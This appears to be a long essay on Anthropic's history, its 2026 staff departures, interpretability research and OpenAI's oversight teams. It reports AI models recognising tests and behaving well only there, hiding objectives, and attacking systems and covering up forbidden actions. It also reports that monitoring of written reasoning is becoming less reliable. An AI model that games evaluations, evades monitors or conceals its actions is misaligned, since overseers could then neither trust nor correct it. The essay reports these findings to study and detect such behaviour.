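About 94 of the roughly 300 pages in Anthropic's prospectus cover risks. The company warned investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people inside it share this concern. Companies list dangers in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so such warnings alone are weak evidence of what their leaders believe.

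Some of the warnings Nolan quotes, however, are unusually specific and concern the safety work itself. Claude writes a large and growing share of Anthropic's code and does more and more of its research, including safety research. A misaligned model could therefore undermine the work meant to detect misalignment, or introduce weaknesses into the next model's training. Anthropic also disclosed that its models have become better at evading some safety techniques, for example by hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". It doubted that the insurance industry as a whole could cover a catastrophic accident.

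Mowshowitz thought the prospectus played down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make sacrifices for safety, to make the company sound as normal as possible. In his reading, the business plan centers on "closing the loop", meaning using AI to build better AI, and Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company, but will slow the development of leading models only if the rest of the industry does too.

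He also put the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. No outsider can say how much of that counts as public good in the sense of Amodei's memo, since the company uses the same chips to serve customers, do safety research and train its next model. Anthropic has promised at least 5 per cent of its stock to a public benefit fund, and the founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, according to ABC News. These pledges are large, but they do not affect how fast the company builds AI.

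### Did the founders speed up AI?

Critics of Anthropic start with what its founders did before the company existed. Four of the seven co-founders helped write the scaling-laws paper, and the group then trained GPT-3 and published its methods. Hao concluded that no other company, including Google, put unlimited money into scaling until ChatGPT came out. After seeing GPT-3, Jeff Dean urged his colleagues at Google to pool their computing power for one giant model, but the company's leaders did not adopt his suggestion.

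The idea of scaling up language models also spread as researchers changed jobs, taking with them their knowledge of how to build powerful systems as well as how to make them safe. According to Hao, Geoffrey Irving brought a memo from OpenAI to DeepMind that argued for scaling, and DeepMind gave this work more resources after GPT-3 appeared.

The founders and their colleagues had several defences at the time, including that someone else would soon have scaled up language models anyway. That is a good argument for RLHF, because other groups were already working on similar methods. It is weaker for GPT-3, since Google had invented the type of network it used and still held back. Google would presumably have gone ahead eventually, but a delay of a year or more seems quite possible.

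Another defence of scaling up early was that it avoids a hardware overhang. If developers hold back while computer chips keep improving, someone can later combine the new ideas with a huge stock of unused chips, and AI will improve in a sudden jump. Scaling up early makes progress smoother and gives society time to react. Christiano thought in hindsight that this effect was real, and guessed that it mattered more than all the additional safety work people would have done if AI had progressed more slowly. But companies that buy chips also encourage manufacturers to make more. Microsoft built new data centres for OpenAI and Nvidia increased production, so early scaling did not simply use up a fixed stock.

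Amodei had argued that a careful laboratory could build the model first and delay its release. This failed in 2020 because he did not control the release, but at Anthropic he did. The company trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of selling it. It released Claude only in 2023, after OpenAI had launched ChatGPT and public models had narrowed the gap. This is the clearest case of the founders giving up a lead, and they probably lost a great deal by it.

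Anthropic's restraint did not last. In April 2023 TechCrunch obtained an investor presentation in which Anthropic planned to spend $1 billion over 18 months on a model ten times as capable as the strongest then available. In October 2024 Anthropic released an early agent that could operate a computer, before its main competitors did.

Shaya Zarkesh joined that month to do reinforcement learning research on computer use and later led a research infrastructure team. *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) describes how Anthropic's strategy changed. The company was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then decided to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to see pushing towards AI that improves itself as desirable. Zarkesh believes Anthropic has sped up the race by advancing the frontier itself, helping Chinese developers who trained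 their models on Claude's outputs, and putting pressure on OpenAI and Google to concentrate on self-improving AI.

Karnofsky, who is married to Daniela Amodei and now works at Anthropic, has given the most direct reply. He thinks too many AI companies do not want to slow down at all, and he rejects the idea that everyone in AI would like to and keeps going only because of the competition. These companies would be delighted if Anthropic dropped out, because they would have a better chance of winning and could more easily hire people who want to be at the frontier. By staying, he argues, Anthropic can develop cheap safety measures that its competitors might adopt.

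This is a reasonable case against closing Anthropic in 2026, when several other companies are close behind or ahead. It is less relevant to whether the founders should have started it in 2021, when far fewer companies were competing, and it doesn't explain why Anthropic gave up its earlier aim of staying near the frontier without pushing it forward. On the evidence so far, the charge is strongest for the founders' years at OpenAI, because hardly anyone else was doing the same work then.

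### Joe Carlsmith on working for an AI company

Open Philanthropy had hoped to influence OpenAI through a board seat, and by 2025 some of its staff were influencing Anthropic from the inside. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, joined Anthropic that November to help write the document that describes how Claude should think and behave. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), he went through the reasons someone worried about AI might refuse such a job.

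He first considered whether Anthropic does more harm than good. He thought its effect was probably positive, because a leading AI company can do useful things that outsiders can't, such as setting an example in how it tests for danger, sharing credible evidence of risk and supporting regulation. He thought these benefits outweighed what Anthropic added to the race, and he felt worse about the AI industry when he imagined it without Anthropic. But he was less sure of this than he would have liked.

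He also said the answer did not settle whether he should work there. A person can do good inside a harmful institution, and he knew safety researchers at companies he considered worse than Anthropic who seemed to be doing the right thing. This argument works for one person at a time, but if hundreds of people accept it, the company gains a skilled and principled workforce, and its overall effect matters again.

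Others think safety-minded people should concentrate on restraining AI companies, which is easier from outside. Carlsmith agreed that restraint was extremely important, but thought the extra time would be useful only if somebody spent it learning how to make AI safe. He didn't want to rely entirely on a pause so long that technical progress became unnecessary.

Carlsmith had less of an answer to the worry that Anthropic already employs too many of the field's best people. They may come to think alike or hesitate to criticise the company, and a single failure could affect most of them at once. He called this a real concern and accepted that he was making it worse, because he thought he could do this job better at Anthropic than elsewhere. As the field's largest institution, Anthropic has given safety researchers resources they never had before, but it has also made much of the field's talent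 dependent on one company's decisions.

Carlsmith took precautions against being changed by the job. Anthropic agreed that he needed its approval only for writing about his work there. He planned to arrange his finances so that he could afford both to leave and to see the shares fall. He also said that taking the job did not mean he endorsed everything the company did. He was considerably more worried about misaligned AI than he thought the typical employee was, and he thought he might have pushed harder for regulation.

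### The resignations of 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and left the AI industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. In a post reproduced in Harici's *Researcher quits Anthropic and warns AI firms gamble with lives*, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) added that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. Giving up that money shows that he was sincere, but not that he was right. By the time of the Axios report, the platform had counted more than 115 million views of his announcement.

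Hubinger publicly agreed with him the next day, writing "Jacob is correct here" and putting the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, quotes the rest of his reply. Hubinger thought the company was making an honest effort, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and saw no clear sign that Anthropic would find one in time. The percentage is a personal guess, but his remark about the plan carries more weight because he runs the group that is supposed to make one and had commercial reasons to sound more confident.

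Coxon thought the safety researchers' work was inadequate to the pressure they worked under, though he had not accused them of faking it. He also thought private companies should not decide alone to build such systems. Hubinger stayed, so he evidently drew a different conclusion from similar beliefs.

Joe Benton, who had worked under Hubinger on the safety team, left about two weeks before Coxon. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) wrote that many of his former colleagues were terrified of the systems they were building but felt trapped, because if they stopped, less conscientious people would take their place. He thought competition led every leading company to spend too little on safety, and that Anthropic had avoided an incident as serious as OpenAI's worst partly by luck.

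Benton would settle for holding AI progress at its present speed. He believed engineers could build the tools for this, but that companies lacked political support and might break competition law if they agreed to restrain themselves. He also doubted that political support would come while only the companies could see what was happening at the frontier. So he took the skills he had developed on Anthropic's safety team to METR, which Beth Barnes founded, to help show that independent checks are possible.

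Zarkesh left at around the same time but published his letter only in late November, after hundreds of conversations with people at other laboratories, in AI safety and in the media. He mainly argues that Anthropic's mission distorts its judgment. If the company justifies pushing the frontier by saying that nobody else can be trusted to lead, its staff have a reason to keep distrusting everyone else, because a more charitable view of OpenAI would make their own work harder to defend. He thought this had made Anthropic too hostile towards its competitors and China and had hampered cooperation between them. He wrote that he did not see the extent of his own motivated reasoning until he had left. Carlsmith had worried about this kind of distortion before joining the company.

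Zarkesh may have picked up some of the other laboratories' biases in those conversations. But he still considered Anthropic's founding premise sincere, and praised the company for publishing alignment research, raising awareness of AI's risks and working with politicians on regulation. More recently, Anthropic had delayed its next big training run and moved a substantial number of capabilities researchers to safety, without waiting for its competitors to do the same. When Mowshowitz read the prospectus a month earlier, he had not expected the company to make these sacrifices alone.

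## The interpretability group from Google Brain to Anthropic

Chris Olah took his interpretability research from Google Brain to OpenAI and then to Anthropic. It was the only line of safety research at OpenAI that mostly moved to Anthropic with its leader. The main aim of Anthropic's interpretability team remained a complete account of how a network works until 2026, when the team moved much of its effort to safety problems in current models.

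### Pictures of neurons at Google Brain

Olah has no university degree. He became known for a blog that explained neural networks in unusually clear diagrams, and at Google Brain he looked for ways to visualize what happens inside them.

A neural network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron takes in numbers from the layer before and puts out a single number, its activation. Training sets the strength of each connection between neurons, called a weight. In 2017 Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert published *Feature Visualization*, which explained how to produce an image that activates a chosen neuron strongly. They started from random noise, x, and repeatedly changed every pixel in the direction that raised the neuron's activation, a:

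x ← x + η · ∂a/∂x

Here η is the size of each step. Goodfellow's method for fooling an image network uses the same kind of calculation, and plain feature visualisation also tends to produce meaningless speckle. Olah and his co-authors shifted, rotated and rescaled the image slightly between steps, so that only patterns that withstood these changes remained. The resulting images showed recognisable fur, eyes and wheels.

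In 2019 Shan Carter of Google led a follow-up with Olah that used the activations from a million photographs to draw a map of what a network had learned. The part of the map that distinguished great white sharks from grey whales included something like the stitching on a baseball. The researchers predicted from this that a baseball could mislead the network, and when they pasted one onto a photograph of a grey whale, the network classified it as a great white shark.

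These articles appeared in *Distill*, an online journal that Olah and Carter helped start in 2017 for research with interactive diagrams. Its volunteer editors stopped publishing in July 2021, citing burnout and doubts about whether such articles needed a journal. Anthropic's group continues the format, publishing long illustrated articles on its own website.

### Circuits at OpenAI

Olah moved to OpenAI in 2018, and Schubert and Carter later joined him. He began studying networks' weights as well as pictures of what activates their neurons, because the pictures do not explain how a network computes those activations. His team, Clarity, concentrated on InceptionV1, a Google image-recognition network with about 10,000 neurons. Distill described this as "still on a scale that a group effort could attack".

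*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) presents three claims as speculative: that networks consist of understandable features, such as a curve or a floppy ear; that weights connect these features into circuits, which researchers can also understand; and that similar features and circuits form in different networks. The evidence for the third claim was only anecdotal.

Their best example was a family of ten neurons in an early layer. Each responds to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels in a particular orientation, and together they cover the full circle. *Curve Detectors* reports that they activate at only 10 per cent of positions in an image. The team tested this explanation in seven ways, including generating images that activated the neurons, examining photographs that activated them, and drawing artificial curves. They also rotated photographs and found that as one neuron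 stopped responding, the next in the family started.

The other three tests used the weights. A curve detector receives positive weights from simpler detectors for similar curves, arranged along the shape of the curve, and negative weights from detectors for the opposite orientation. Later neurons use its output to find circles and spirals. Olah also set all the weights of an artificial version by hand, and *Curve Circuits* (2021) found that its responses were similar to those of the real neurons across a range of sizes and orientations. This is unusually strong evidence, because someone who had misunderstood the mechanism probably could not have rebuilt it. The tests could not rule out that the neurons sometimes also respond to something else.

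*Zoom In* describes in its author notes how the skill spread. Olah made the first attempts and built several tools. Gabriel Goh extended the work and found the first recurring pattern. Nick Cammarata then traced much larger circuits and did the detailed work on curves, while Schubert studied another family of neurons. Olah advised them throughout. The team also tried to train outsiders through an open chat channel. It had more than 300 members in mid-2020, of whom only about 20 were active, and more than 600 members by January 2021.

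The team soon found neurons that did not fit the first claim. One responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues called such neurons polysemantic and considered them a major obstacle. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, a researcher has to untangle 25 possible connections from a single weight.

A circuit for cars seemed to explain where these neurons came from. One layer had a neuron that detected cars by responding to windows above wheels. The next layer spread the car signal over several neurons that mainly detected dogs. The team called this superposition, meaning that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by using a combination of neurons for each concept. A later layer could still separate the concepts as long as cars and dogs rarely appeared together.

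### Separating concepts at Anthropic

At Anthropic, Olah's group turned from images to language models and made superposition its central problem. In 2022 Nelson Elhage and colleagues studied it in networks small enough to understand completely:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The input x is a list of n features. W compresses it into m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and Wᵀ expands them back into n. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, b is an adjustable offset, and training makes the output x′ as close to x as possible. When many features were present at once, the network kept the m most important and dropped the rest, but it kept more than m when each feature was rare. For instance, it could store five features in two numbers by pointing them towards the corners of a pentagon. This proved that superposition can happen, but not that it is the reason real neurons are hard to read.

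If it is the reason, researchers need a way to separate the concepts again. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that does this by rewriting a set of activations x as a sum of a few items from a long list of features:

f = ReLU(Ax + c), x̂ = Df + d

The first step calculates how strongly each feature is present, using the weights A and the offset c. The second rebuilds the activations from those strengths, using D and d. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·Σfᵢ, where the first term penalises a poor reconstruction and the second penalises using many features at once.

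*Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), by Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, applied this method to a language model with one layer and 512 neurons, and mostly studied a decomposition into 4,096 features. A rater scored features and neurons on how clear their meaning was, without knowing which were which. The median feature scored 12 out of 14, and the median neuron scored 0. Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues, working outside the large laboratories, had published the same method a few weeks earlier.

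*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied the same method, sparse autoencoders, to the older image network and found curve detectors that had not been visible in single neurons, including some for orientations missing from the original family.

In May 2024 the group scaled the method up to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. The largest autoencoder had 34 million features, although about 65 per cent never activated in a large sample of text. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and photographs. When the researchers fixed its activation at ten times the normal maximum, Claude described itself as the bridge. The set of features still appeared incomplete, because activations rebuilt from it differed noticeably from the originals.

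*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published in March 2025, traced some of the steps Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller commercial model, takes to get from a question to an answer, which a list of features doesn't show. The researchers trained a more readable replacement for parts of the model, with 30 million features, and calculated how much each active feature contributed to later ones. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas, which then activated features for Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered Sacramento. When the model was writing a rhyming couplet, features for the final word were active before it began the second line.

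These are impressive findings about a model that people were using. But the method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and a prompt of a few dozen words could take hours to analyse. The published examples were successes, so they provide little evidence about the other prompts.

Anthropic also has commercial reasons to want this research. Dario Amodei has pointed out that companies avoid AI in some high-stakes work, such as finance, because nobody can fully set limits on its behavior. Better interpretability would therefore open up markets as well as help with safety. This is a mild capability externality, since it would make AI more widely used without necessarily making it more powerful.

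### Why the work stopped at OpenAI

Olah's departure from OpenAI is the closest thing to an experiment in the history of the early safety groups. Hilton acknowledged in *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* that most interpretability research there stopped after Olah left. Several of Olah's former team members stayed, but most of them no longer worked on interpretability. Hilton was otherwise defending his employer, which makes this admission more credible.

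Cammarata and Goh, who had helped develop the methods and had worked with Olah for years, were among those who stayed at OpenAI. OpenAI therefore still had much of the team's tacit knowledge, as well as the published papers, but these were not enough to keep the programme going.

The most natural explanation is that the programme lost its leader. Hilton wrote that OpenAI largely let researchers choose their own directions, and that he would expect it to welcome anyone talented enough who wanted to lead new alignment work. If so, the programme lacked someone to persuade colleagues and recruits that it was worth years of their time. Two other explanations are possible, and one case isn't enough to tell which of the three mattered. The people most committed to interpretability may have been the ones who left. GPT-3 had also just made language models far more important to OpenAI, so a team that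 had studied curve detectors in an image network in detail may have seemed less useful there.

The halt lasted about two years. In 2023 Cammarata started a project at OpenAI in which GPT-4 wrote an explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in the largest version of GPT-2. Goh, Jan Leike, and Jeff Wu from the human feedback team also took part. In June 2024 an OpenAI team that included Goh and Wu trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4. In a December 2025 survey of the field, Arb Research again listed interpretability among OpenAI's safety teams.

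OpenAI therefore caught up on sparse autoencoders within months of Anthropic's first paper on them. Published results and experienced people made this possible once somebody at OpenAI decided to draw on them. Almost nobody there had done so for two years, and during that time Anthropic chose the problems that most of the field then worked on.

### Where the people went

Neel Nanda is the clearest example of someone who worked in Olah's programme and now leads a group elsewhere. An online profile, *Neel Nanda*, lists Anthropic as an earlier employer, and he co-authored the group's first paper there, published in December 2021. He then built TransformerLens, free software for examining language models, which made such work much easier for people outside the big companies. His December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, presented his Google DeepMind team's new strategy. His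 time at Anthropic was short, so his later success owes at least as much to his own work as to Olah's training.

Cammarata's link to Olah is closer, but he does not appear to lead a group. He is a researcher at Goodfire, a company founded in 2024 to develop and sell interpretability tools. Its chief scientist, Tom McGrath, came from DeepMind and had never worked for Olah, though the two were exchanging ideas by 2020. *Zoom In* thanks McGrath for comparing interpretability to a science that has not yet agreed on its basic questions. So Goodfire is only partly an offshoot of Olah's group. Anthropic invested in the company in 2025.

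People have also moved from OpenAI to Anthropic. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) lists Jeff Wu and Dan Mossing among its co-authors at Anthropic. Both had worked on OpenAI's 2023 neuron project. Daniel Ziegler, formerly of OpenAI's human feedback team, is also a co-author. Anthropic has therefore benefited from training that OpenAI paid for after the split.

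The field no longer depends on any of these groups. According to Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for 80,000 Hours, it grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in about five years. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a joint review, had authors from more than ten organisations, including Anthropic, DeepMind and several universities. Most of them had never worked with Olah, but they could learn the subject from papers, free software and training programmes such as MATS.

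### DeepMind's case for practical work

Nanda told Wiblin that the most ambitious version of the research was probably dead, because he saw no way to understand deeply and reliably what an AI system is thinking. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, describes his team's response. Each project should now help with a specific safety problem, and researchers should try the simplest method first and check their progress on a task they can succeed or fail at.

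The team thought its 2024 work on sparse autoencoders had gone slowly partly because it lacked such tests. It had judged the autoencoders by how accurately they reconstructed a model's activations, but nobody knew how small the error had to be for the result to be useful. Practical tests were more informative. The team had expected a classifier built on the autoencoder's features to handle unfamiliar data better, but it mostly did not. The autoencoders were still good at finding things nobody had thought to look for.

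The team's main example came from Anthropic. When Anthropic ran its alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of bad behaviour had fallen to zero, because the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well in them. Jack Lindsey's team took a pair of contrasting prompts, recorded the model's activations on each, and used the difference to obtain a direction, v, that represented awareness of being tested. They then subtracted some of it from the activations h while the model worked:

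h′ = h − αv

The number α sets the strength of the change. The model misbehaved in about 8 per cent of cases when the direction was partly removed. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this much simpler method. Google DeepMind notes that it is hard to be sure such an intervention only makes the model less aware of the test and has no side effects. Even so, the 8 per cent rate was a good reason not to trust the rate of zero.

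DeepMind's team conceded that much of this is no longer mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer networks. It thought the label mattered less than the researchers, whose "skills, tools, and tastes" carry over to other safety problems. For example, they know how to work with a model's internals and how to test competing explanations when nobody knows the right answer. The team had an interest in finding a new use for its skills, but the Sonnet test gives its argument some support, since researchers who had spent years studying activations fixed an evaluation that had stopped working.

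### Anthropic's new priorities

A year later, Lindsey (2026) announced a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team had aimed to break models into interpretable parts and describe how those parts produce behaviour, but a complete account had proved difficult. It now puts more effort into research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It still does some basic research, including studies that describe a model's thinking at a higher level than individual parts.

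Lindsey gave urgent reasons for the change. Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take, and somebody had to find out why. Monitoring a model by reading its written reasoning was also becoming less reliable. Without writing down its reasoning, Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve harder problems than earlier Claude models could, and OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. These findings make it riskier to rely on Shah's guess that such monitoring has several useful years left, though they do not refute it.

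One of the new methods translates activations into text. One language model reads a set of activations and describes them, and a second tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained the two models together by reinforcement learning, rewarding descriptions that preserved the information needed for the reconstruction. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method uncovered cases in which the model apparently recognised that it was being tested but did not say so.

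This training rewards a description for being useful to the second model, not directly for being true, so the researchers checked their main findings with other methods. A forum post, *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, objects that nobody can trace a description back to the part of the activations that produced it, and that the first model may invent the thoughts a monitor is looking for. This is a serious weakness in a safety tool. By contrast, the team could check every step of its explanation of curve detectors, though these had no practical use. Lindsey says that Anthropic now uses production monitors built on tools that turn activity into text, but that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

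### Were the neurons readable all along?

While the largest teams were moving away from complete explanation, Cammarata, one of the original Circuits researchers, argued that they had given up on neurons for the wrong reason. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), he went back to the car circuit that had introduced superposition. It was the only circuit of its kind that he and Olah had shown, and he has never seen another. The theory required a later neuron to recover the car from the combination of dog neurons, but he found none that did. He now thinks he and Olah misread ordinary generalisation as a way of packing in unrelated concepts.

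He also retrained InceptionV1 with later design improvements, keeping its size and training data the same. He had found almost no interpretable neurons in the original's last layer, but 99 to 100 per cent of those in the new version were easy to interpret. He concluded that the original network had an ordinary learning problem and that weak tools had made it look worse.

For language models, Cammarata counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. In preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese model, he estimated that about 90 per cent of these had one main function and another 7 per cent had two related functions. Many neurons that look polysemantic developed in small steps. One first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata warns that the percentages depend on how weak an activation must be to be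 ignored and on what counts as a single function.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) supports part of his argument. Shone and Dunlap looked at both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron in a Llama model responds to two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the Gospel of John. In both cases it makes the word "John" more likely. Shone worked on this through a fellowship programme at Anthropic, so the company was supporting research on single neurons even as its main team changed direction.

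| Study | Network | Method | Finding about neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Small model with one layer | A person rated how clear each neuron's meaning was | Median score of 0 out of 14 |
| OpenAI, 2023 | GPT-2 | GPT-4 wrote explanations and tested them | About 1.7 per cent interpretable, by the most generous measure |
| Cammarata, 2026 | Qwen3-32B | Preliminary checks, by sign of activation | About 90 per cent have one main job |
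| Shone and Dunlap, 2026 | Models including Llama 3.1 8B | Examined what each neuron adds to the output | Two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent of sampled cases or fewer |

These studies used different models and definitions, so the table does not measure how much clearer neurons have become. Better tools account for some of the difference, since researchers in 2023 had only weak AI systems to help them write explanations. A looser idea of what counts as one job may also contribute. The case against superposition is strongest for the original car circuit, because Cammarata helped discover it and had reason to defend it. The case is less certain for language models in general.

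Single neurons also have some practical value. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* reports that they detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than a classifier trained on labelled examples. Using them to change a model's behaviour worked about as well as using trained methods, and they helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in a model.

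If Cammarata is right, the founders of the Circuits project chose a good method and abandoned it because of a mistaken diagnosis. Researchers could return to studying a network neuron by neuron, with AI agents doing most of the work. The toy models and sparse autoencoders would still be useful, but less central than Anthropic's group assumed for several years. Lindsey's reasons for changing priorities would mostly still hold, because a company that has to explain a recent incident cannot wait until researchers have mapped the whole network.

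Readable neurons would not be enough for a complete explanation either. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons, 160 times as many as InceptionV1, and someone would still have to explain how they work together over a long task. Cammarata's colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others argue in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026) that this is manageable because only a small share of neurons matters at any moment. In one Qwen model, keeping just the strongest 8 per cent or so of the neurons they tested raised the prediction error by only 2.9 per cent.

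inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply by a little-known author, applied the same limit on error to 23 open models. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token, a word or piece of a word, fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest model has so many more neurons that the number needed rose about twentyfold.

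## The oversight team that moved from OpenAI to Anthropic

Chris Olah took his interpretability research from OpenAI to Anthropic when Anthropic was founded. Jan Leike left DeepMind at the start of 2021 to lead OpenAI's alignment team, then took his work on scalable oversight to Anthropic in 2024. Some of his researchers also moved to Anthropic, and others stayed at OpenAI.

Leike's team at OpenAI aimed to train AI systems with human feedback, train them to help people evaluate AI, and train them to do alignment research, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023). InstructGPT came out of the work on human feedback. Leike has pursued the other two aims at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

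### Models that criticise answers

A person who checks an AI system's work can miss mistakes, especially if training has led the system to give answers that merely look good. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues tried having a model write down what is wrong with an answer and letting the person decide whether the criticism is fair.

The main task was to summarise one aspect of a short text. In one example, the narrator describes a quiet king called Steve, and the summary sets the story in a medieval kingdom. The critique points out that the story is set in the video game Minecraft. Paid raters wrote summaries, critiques and improved summaries, and judged whether other critiques were valid. The data covered more than 6,000 questions about some 2,000 texts. A language model was then trained to imitate the raters' writing and judgments,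 without reinforcement learning. The same model wrote both the summaries and the critiques, so it had the same knowledge for both tasks.

Raters who saw the model's critiques found about 50 per cent more flaws. They also found flaws planted in misleading summaries 50 per cent more often. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, even though their own summaries were harder to fault. Unlike small models, they could also use critiques to improve those summaries.

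Saunders and colleagues also compared how well a model could detect that an answer was flawed with how well it could explain the flaw. They found no clear sign that explanation was catching up with detection as models grew, so even large models may detect problems that they leave out of their critiques, and a person relying on those critiques would miss them. Most of the texts were short enough for a rater to read in a few minutes, so the experiment is weak evidence about work that people could not check unaided.

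### A plan to solve the problem by 2027

In July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) conceded that the company had no way to control an AI system much smarter than people. It said that RLHF, which OpenAI had just made famous, would not be enough because it relies on people's ability to judge what a system does. OpenAI formed a new team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever to try to solve the main technical problems within four years, and most of Leike's previous team joined it. Leike gave the deadline as mid-2027 in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023).

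The team planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then run it on a vast amount of computing power. AI assistants would help train this automated researcher. The team would search automatically for bad behaviour and worrying patterns inside the network, and would train misaligned models on purpose to see whether its methods caught them. OpenAI would count the problem as solved only if it could convince the wider machine-learning and safety community that it was.

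Mowshowitz called this "a real and meaningful commitment of serious firepower" in *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, but he was deeply sceptical of the plan and did not see how it made the hard parts easier. One difficulty is that people have to trust the first automated researcher before they can rely on its findings about trusting AI. They can check much of its work while it is only about as capable as a person, but they lose that ability as it improves.

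### Weak teachers and strong students

In 2023 nobody could test how well people supervise a system much smarter than themselves, because no such system existed. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, replaced the person with a small model and the smarter system with a large one. They trained the small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, which it did with some mistakes. Then they trained the large model on those labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on the correct answers. They measured success by the share of the performance gap that the large model recovered:

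PGR = (A − W) / (C − W)

W is the small model's accuracy, A is the large model's accuracy after learning from the small one, and C is the large model's accuracy after learning from correct answers. If W is 60 per cent, A is 75 and C is 90, the large model has recovered half the gap between W and C.

In the experiment, the large model might learn to copy its teacher's mistakes, since the training rewards that. But it may already be able to do the task because of the text it was trained on, in which case the teacher only has to show it which task to do.

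The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest had used about ten million times as much computing power in training as the smallest. With a teacher at the level of GPT-2, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap on a set of 22 language tasks. Burns and colleagues then changed the quantity that training minimises, to make the student more confident in its own view:

L = (1 − α) · H(w, f) + α · H(f̂, f)

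In this formula, f is the student's prediction, w is the teacher's label, and f̂ is the student's prediction rounded to yes or no. H measures disagreement, and α sets how much weight the student's own rounded prediction gets. The student can therefore keep a confident prediction that differs from the teacher's label. On the language tasks, this raised the typical recovery to nearly 80 per cent.

No method worked well in every setting. Recovery was particularly poor when the models had to predict which ChatGPT answers people prefer, as reward models do in RLHF. Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work, and they did not recommend their own methods for practical use.

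They also pointed out ways in which the experiment was easier than the real problem. GPT-4's training data included a great deal of text by people who could do these tasks, but nobody will have written down what only a superhuman system has learned. Such a system will probably also be very good at predicting what people would say, which makes it easier to copy their mistakes. While developing their methods, the researchers often checked them against the correct answers, which won't be available for a superhuman system's hardest work. They did keep GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks out of that process.

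The team published its code, and the experiments can use any pair of a weak and a strong model, so researchers without much money can work on the problem. Theorists have also studied it. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, a strong student can outperform its weak teacher by at least as much as the two disagree. Its other results suggest that the main limits are the teacher's quality and the training objective, and that a student should not train for too long on flawed labels.

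### The missing computing power

OpenAI had promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured by July 2023, to be used over four years. Kahn (2024) spoke to half a dozen people who knew the team's work and reported, in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that it never got anything close to that. The team had an ordinary budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter, and managers routinely rejected its requests for more. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati was among those involved in the decisions.

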